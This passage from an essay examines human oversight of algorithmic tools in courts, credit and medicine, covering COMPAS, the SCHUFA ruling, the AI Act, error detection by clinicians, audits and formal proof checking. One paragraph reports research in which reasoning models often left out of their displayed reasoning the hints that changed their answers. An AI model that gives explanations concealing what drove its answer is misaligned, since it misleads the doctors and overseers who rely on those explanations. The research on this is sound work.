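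The court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check much of the information that went into the scores, such as his criminal record and his own answers, even though he couldn't see how the tool weighted it. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must include warnings that, among other things, the method is secret, the scores describe groups and not individuals, and some studies had raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than they are.

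These rules rely on the judge as the safeguard, but a judge can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence, even one that the score has influenced. The warning also doesn't specify how much less weight she should give the score. She would have better evidence of her independence if she wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the score than if she explained her reasons afterwards.

### European law and the nominal reviewer

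Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, usually with a right to have a person step in. The obvious way to avoid the rule is to have an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

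The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to give her the article's protection, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

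Under the judgment, having a human reviewer is not enough; what matters is what the reviewer actually contributes. Oddly, this makes a score's legal status depend on what someone other than its producer does with it. A bank is in a better position if its staff regularly look beyond the score and reach different conclusions than if they never do. But banks could respond by encouraging pointless overrides, so a regulator would need to look at the reasons for overrides as well as their number.

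In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. Such an explanation would let the customer correct a wrong input, but it wouldn't show that the assessment predicts well.

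A separate EU directive with a similar rule, rather than the GDPR, generally governs criminal courts and police. The EU's AI Act also covers some of their systems. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. American law on medical software similarly takes into account whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

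Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to provide competent human oversight, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes. But a reviewer with the training and authority to override a score can still make the results worse by doing so, as most of the judges in Angelova's study did.

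### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. After reviewing 41 policies, Green reasons roughly as follows:

1. Many policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.
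3. So the condition offers little protection, but it makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.
4. Agencies should therefore have to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to approve it.

*Risk Assessment as Policy* studies American immigration officers who used a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release and began recommending detention much more often. Officers could still override it, but they became only slightly more likely to do so, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. The software change had therefore changed detention policy, even though a person still formally made every decision.

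The child-welfare study is the best evidence against Green's second step, because the workers noticed many faulty scores. Without the workers, the software fault would have determined which families the county investigated. The bail study supports Green, since most judges made worse predictions when they overrode the tool. So it matters what task a policy gives the reviewer. People with access to the original records seem able to catch wrong inputs, but there is much less reason to expect them to improve on a working tool's predictions. Where they reject the tool's aims, as in Virginia, lawmakers should settle the disagreement.

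Another reply is that removing the reviewer would be worse. A person facing detention should be able to put her case to somebody who can act on it, even if the reviewer predicts no better than the tool. Green can accept this, because he isn't arguing for full automation. If neither the tool nor the oversight works well enough, the agency can decide not to use the tool.

The strongest practical objection to Green's proposal is that agencies can't always test oversight before they adopt a system, since reviewers may behave differently in a laboratory. One way around this is to run a trial in real hearings, as Dane County did. It introduced the PSA in a random half of hearings and measured both what officials decided and what happened to the defendants. The trial found no harm, but also none of the benefits the county had hoped for. Under Green's proposal, the county would then have to explain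 why it should use the PSA at all.

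## Outputs that the user cannot check

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores because they could open a family's records and see that something was missing. Other reviewers have nothing to compare an output with, or have the evidence but can't use it. They still have to decide whether to act, and the advice to rely on software without trusting it is hardest to follow in their situation.

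### Five ways that checking fails

The best-known problem is opacity: users can't follow how a system produced its output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the example of a program that detects skin cancer in images. A dermatologist can't explain how it reached its answer, but she can often confirm the answer by sending a sample of the mole to a laboratory. Some opacity is avoidable. Loomis couldn't see how COMPAS weighted his answers because the company kept its method secret, though it could have published it. Publication wouldn't remove the opacity of a neural network whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow.

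A system may also be better than its user at the task. Suppose a program marks a mammogram as suspicious, and the radiologist looks again and still finds nothing. If the program can detect cancers that radiologists can't see, she learns very little from her second look about whether it is right. To find out, she needs a biopsy or has to wait.

Sometimes the user never learns the outcome. A judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score won't find out whether the defendant would have come to court if released, which is the selective labels problem again.

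Checking an output can also take as much work as doing the task. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how to treat a patient with two illnesses, and the chatbot bases its recommendation on a dozen studies. Ashoo divides the check into three steps. The doctor first has to confirm that the studies exist and contain what the chatbot attributes to them. She then has to decide whether the chatbot interpreted each study correctly, including which patients the study excluded. Last, she has to judge whether the recommendation follows from all the studies together and suits her patient. She can do the first step quickly, but by the end of the third she has done more or less all the work of answering the question herself.

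Finally, the user may have lost the skill needed to check the output. A specialist who has examined bowels for years with a program that outlines growths may become worse at finding them unaided. Her own judgment is then a less reliable check on the program.

Opacity and uncheckable outputs don't always occur together. The PSA is transparent, since anyone can redo its arithmetic, but nobody can check its prediction about a defendant who stays in jail. The skin cancer program is opaque, but its answers are often easy to check.

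### Whether relying without checking is trust

Uncheckable outputs give critics an argument against the distinction between trust and reliance:

1. To rely properly on an artefact, one has to monitor how well it works.
2. Users can't monitor outputs of this kind.
3. So they must either refuse the outputs or rely on them without monitoring.
4. On some accounts, relying without monitoring is trust.
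5. So people who use these outputs either trust an artefact or rely on it improperly.

Refusing is not a safe way out, because a patient may die of a cancer that the program would have found.

Anyone who thinks that trust makes betrayal possible can reject the fourth step, which depends on accounts like Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's. The first step is ambiguous about who should monitor an artefact. Somebody should, but it doesn't have to be the user. An airline passenger can properly rely on an altimeter she has never seen, because pilots and engineers check it.

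Critics can add that laypeople can't check human experts either, since a patient who asks a second doctor about the first then depends on both. Hardwig points out that experts depend on each other in the same way. He describes a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't know how the team got a given number. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. If we accept unchecked advice from people all the time, it seems arbitrary to object to unchecked advice from a program.

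Defenders of the distinction between trust and reliance reply that it depends on whether the adviser is answerable to the user, not on whether the user can check the output. A patient can't check a radiologist's reading, but the radiologist has a duty to her to read the scan carefully, which a program with the same track record doesn't have.

This reply saves the distinction, but it gives less practical help than it seems to. Answerability makes people careful mainly when somebody can discover their mistakes. Hardwig notes that bias and bad faith matter less among scientists than between a scientist and a layperson, because other scientists will detect them. A radiologist has to answer for her readings partly because other radiologists can reread the scans. A probation officer who tells a judge that a defendant would flee is also answerable, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody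 can show that the officer was wrong.

Hardwig also requires that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. With an opaque program, there may be no such person. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that such programs are hard to fit into philosophical accounts of science as a network of trust between people. The chain could instead end with people who have evidence of how often the program is right, even though they lack its grounds for a particular output. Whether that is enough depends on how strong such evidence can be.

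### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a layperson's dependence on experts need not be blind, although Hardwig's conclusion can make it sound that way. A novice choosing between two experts may be unable to judge their reasons, but she can still have her own reasons to think one is more likely to be right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, signs of bias, and their track records.

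A novice usually can't judge the premises of an expert's arguments, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, but warns that a quick, smooth reply may come from coaching. This evidence is weaker for chatbots. People tend to become less fluent when they don't know enough to answer, but a chatbot can answer any objection equally smoothly, whether or not the answer is true.

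*Agreement* counts only if it is at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. In general, if expert X believes a hypothesis H, agreement from expert Y supports H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

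A hospital could use a second chatbot to check the first. If the second endorses 90% of the first's correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its endorsement doesn't help the hospital tell which answers are correct. If it endorses 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, its endorsement triples the odds that an answer is correct. Chatbots may well share mistakes, since their developers train them on much of the same text. But a hospital can measure both percentages on questions with known answers, which a novice can hardly ever do with human experts.

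*Appraisals* include degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalents for software are regulatory clearance and published tests, but they are only partly comparable. A doctor who passes her examinations can usually handle many problems that weren't in them, because she has learned methods that apply more widely, whereas a program's test results apply to one version of the program and one sort of patient.

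A user can look for evidence of *bias* in a program's makers, as in a human adviser. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A software company that chooses which of its own tests to publish has a similar interest in the results.

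Goldman thinks a *track record* may be the best evidence, but it is hard to see how a novice could assess one if she can't tell whether an expert's answers are right. Goldman answers that a question can become easier with time. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the astronomer has knowledge the novice lacks.

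Of Goldman's kinds of evidence, track records transfer best to software. A program can quickly process thousands of old scans, far more than a radiologist could read in the same time, and the hospital can compare its outputs with what surgeons and laboratories later found. But this record applies only while the program stays the same, and a company can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name. No one can build a track record when the correct answer never becomes known, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released.

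### Justifying a belief from outside the program

*Computational reliabilism* is a theory of how someone can be justified in believing the results of a process that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018). They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all the elements that matter to justifying its result. They say this can happen because she has no access to some of the steps, or because there are too many to check. A process is *essentially* opaque if human limits mean she could never check them all.

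Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is justified in believing the result of an opaque simulation, without removing the opacity, if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take the idea from Goldman's general theory of justified belief. Goldman compares two good cups of espresso, one from a reliable machine and one from a bad machine that produced it by luck. The cups may taste the same, but only the reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too.

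They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation*. Verification tests whether the software correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- *Robustness analysis*. Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they give the same result. In one example, researchers compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and another based on populations and travel between them.
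- *A history of successes and failures* with similar methods.
- *Expert knowledge*, which is rather weak evidence by itself because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine with an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who can't follow its calculations are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable. A second program that explains the first, for example with a heat map, wouldn't remove the opacity, because the staff can't follow the second program either. Its explanations can still add to the evidence that dose-AI is reliable. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the list of evidence to include the competence of the people who build an algorithm and the research culture they work in.

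One objection is that the evidence of reliability may come from an unreliable method. Durán and Formanek give the example of a housing segregation simulation that needs a random starting pattern. If the program that generates the pattern isn't really random, researchers can't trust the results. Durán and Formanek therefore require researchers to justify their testing methods too, but admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. This is less worrying in medicine than in philosophy, because a chain of tests for a bleed detector can end with a surgeon opening the skull and finding blood.

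A more serious objection is that a program is reliable only for certain cases, and an opaque program gives its user few clues about which ones. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that the reliability of IBM's Watson for Oncology differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity can prevent people from making sure that a model works in new settings and from combining its output well with a clinician's judgement. The paper therefore favours models that people can interpret from the start. If a sepsis model uses a short list of weighted signs, a doctor can see that one of them is misleading for a patient on a particular drug. With an opaque model, the hospital may notice this only after several mistakes.

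That is a good reason to choose an interpretable model when it is about as accurate as an opaque one. When it is much less accurate, the hospital has to weigh the errors doctors could catch by understanding the model against the extra errors it makes. Testing can settle that comparison, so the hospital still needs the kind of evidence that computational reliabilists recommend.

It also matters who has the evidence. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people affected by a computational system, including the public, can't simply assume that its results are correct. A doctor on a night shift can't carry out her own validation study, but she can know that the hospital has done one, what it found, and which patients it left out.

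Durán and Jongsma also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. For the baby's safety, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the program's result, so its reliability doesn't settle what they should do.

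### How well people catch errors

Many rules depend on a qualified reader noticing what is wrong with an output. Ashoo describes a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, that tested whether junior clinicians noticed errors in medical information from the language model GPT-4o. They detected only 15.8% of the *hallucinations*, false statements with no basis in the source material, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

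The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors may do better. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, though doctors may be less alert to mistakes when they are rare.

Explanations could help if they gave reviewers a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested this in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than no explanation. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, discusses a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work, people did better when they had examples to reason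 from, a source to check, or an inconsistency they could notice.

A generated explanation may also leave out what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its displayed reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the experiment still shows that reasoning can look complete when it isn't. If a chatbot recommended a drug because the doctor's question hinted at it, its explanation might mention only the patient's symptoms.

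To address this problem, Lumbroso suggests that people and systems record, with every consequential choice, what would have changed it. Suppose a chatbot recommends a full dose and adds that it would recommend half if the patient's kidneys were failing. The doctor can change the kidney result in her question to show failure and ask again. If the chatbot still recommends a full dose, she has learned that its explanation was wrong without knowing anything about its internal calculations. If it recommends half, the explanation has passed one test, though the dose may still be wrong.

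A reviewer who could once catch errors may lose that ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program for spotting growths in the bowel, looking only at examinations that doctors carried out without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

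This wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, so other changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when they weren't using the program, though that would be no better for a patient whose adenoma they missed. According to Lange, one advantage of the total evidence view is that it keeps users engaged and so protects their expertise. A hospital could protect that expertise more directly by having its specialists do some examinations without the program and tracking how much they find.

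### The FDA's criterion

American law regulates some medical software according to whether its user can check its recommendations. Under a 2016 statute, some decision support software doesn't count as a medical device, so its makers don't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other things, let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the bleed detector in the scan case is a device however clearly it shows the basis for its output.

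The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, describes what a professional needs for such a review. Makers should state the software's purpose and intended patients, describe in plain language how it works, and summarise the data and testing behind it. The software should also show relevant gaps, such as missing patient information. The FDA doesn't expect professionals to be able to review recommendations independently when a decision is urgent.

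The criterion works well for a program that compares a prescription with a published guideline, because the doctor can read the guideline and see whether it applies. The criterion works less well for a language model. The model may give her a list of studies and a plausible argument, but she may not have time for Ashoo's last step, judging whether the conclusion follows from all of them. She can learn how far to rely on the model from general information about its training and testing, but not why it recommended this drug for this patient.

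The rule doesn't ban software that users can't check. In effect, it assigns the checking to the doctor if she can review the recommendation, and otherwise to the FDA. That division is sensible, but the criterion covers only whether a doctor can review the basis, not whether she will catch the errors, and the junior clinicians in the hallucination study could have spotted every false statement. The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy creates a similar problem. According to Ashoo, it holds physicians accountable for harm from the AI they use, while acknowledging that they may be unable to explain exactly how the AI reached a recommendation.

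### Checks that institutions can make

A hospital can learn things about a program that no single doctor could. Da Silva defends using unexplainable AI in health care, at least when the risks are low, provided that it undergoes rigorous performance testing. Da Silva also argues that administrative bodies should have a role in evaluating it.

A *blinded audit* is one way to do this. The hospital picks outputs at random, and experts work out the right answer for each case without seeing the program's output. If the outputs are clinical notes, the experts can grade a mix of notes written by people and by the program without knowing which is which.

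Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, set out a way to classify errors in notes that language models write. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians in this study examined 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups and found hallucinations in 1.47%. They judged 44% of these serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, or about one sentence in 155. If these serious errors were spread evenly, about 18% of notes with 30 sentences would contain at least one. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand whether to count sentences or patients.

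The clearest result an audit can produce is no errors at all. Suppose a hospital audits 300 random outputs and finds nothing wrong. If the program's true error rate were 1%, each output would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance of 300 correct outputs in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

With a true error rate of 2%, the chance would be only 0.2%. So the hospital can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. "95% confidence" means that a hospital that used this method many times would set the limit too low in at most 5% of its audits. A handy approximation for an audit without errors is to divide 3 by the number of outputs. Other results give these limits:

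| Errors found | Outputs audited | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1% still allows up to 1,000 errors in 100,000 outputs, and it averages over easy and hard cases. At Stockholm's rate of bleeding, about 14 of 300 random head scans would show a bleed. If the program found all 14, it could still be missing up to 19% of bleeds. To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital would need to scan more than 6,600 patients to collect 300 scans with a confirmed bleed, and the program would have to miss none of them.

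The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they caught only 15.8% of errors, as the junior clinicians did, finding no errors in 300 outputs would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6.3%. Even experts may disagree about what counts as an error. According to the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, expert evaluators agreed only moderately about the type of hallucination and how risky it was.

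A hospital can measure how well its auditors catch errors by using *planted test cases*. It takes old cases with known answers, adds an error to some of the outputs, and mixes these cases with current ones. If the auditors find 40 of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing about a fifth of real errors of the same kind. The hospital can test its ordinary reviewers the same way, which also gives them a reason to stay alert. It has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them, and the planted errors need to resemble the mistakes the program makes.

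An audit's results hold only while conditions stay the same. *Drift monitoring* means watching for signs that they have changed. The best program in Stockholm flagged about 5% of scans. If a program like that flagged 9% of the next 1,000, something would have changed, perhaps the scanner, the patients or the program itself. The hospital can notice this without knowing which flags are right, and then repeat the audit. But a steady rate doesn't prove that the program is still accurate, since it may be missing more bleeds and raising more false alarms. An update from the manufacturer is a reason to repeat the audit even if nothing looks different.

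These checks deal with most of the ways a user's own checking can fail. An audit doesn't require anyone to understand the program, and checking a few hundred cases is feasible even when each check takes as long as the task itself. If the program detects more than the experts do, the hospital can compare its outputs with biopsies or later diagnoses, as the researchers in the MASAI trial did when they counted interval cancers. But no audit can show whether a detained defendant would have come to court. A court can audit the score's inputs and use differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate its accuracy, but it still has to decide how much detention to base on a prediction it can't test.

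### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematicians have a better solution, which is to have a computer check the proof. Durán reports Humphreys's contrast between proofs, which mathematicians can read and confirm for themselves, and computations, which are too long for that. Computer-checked proofs don't fit this contrast, because they may have millions of steps and perhaps nobody has read them all. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a *kernel* tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

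The reader doesn't need to know how the author found the proof or how often the author is right. Even if a system failed 99 times out of 100, a proof it produced that passed would be as good as any other. The reader only has to be satisfied that the kernel works correctly and that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. The kernel is short enough for specialists to examine closely. The statement matters because the kernel would accept a perfect proof of the wrong theorem. The reader is still relying on an artefact, but other people can check it thoroughly, and she doesn't need to rely on the system that wrote the proof.

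Doctors and judges can't get this for their most important questions, because no set of formal rules leads from a scan to the conclusion that a patient is bleeding. But parts of an output can come in a form that a simple program can test. If a chatbot quotes a line from a patient's record, ordinary software can confirm that the line is there. It can also recalculate a dose and compare the result with the maximum for the patient's weight. If a hospital requires outputs in this form, its doctors have less to check. They still have to decide whether the line in the record is true and whether the patient should have the drug.
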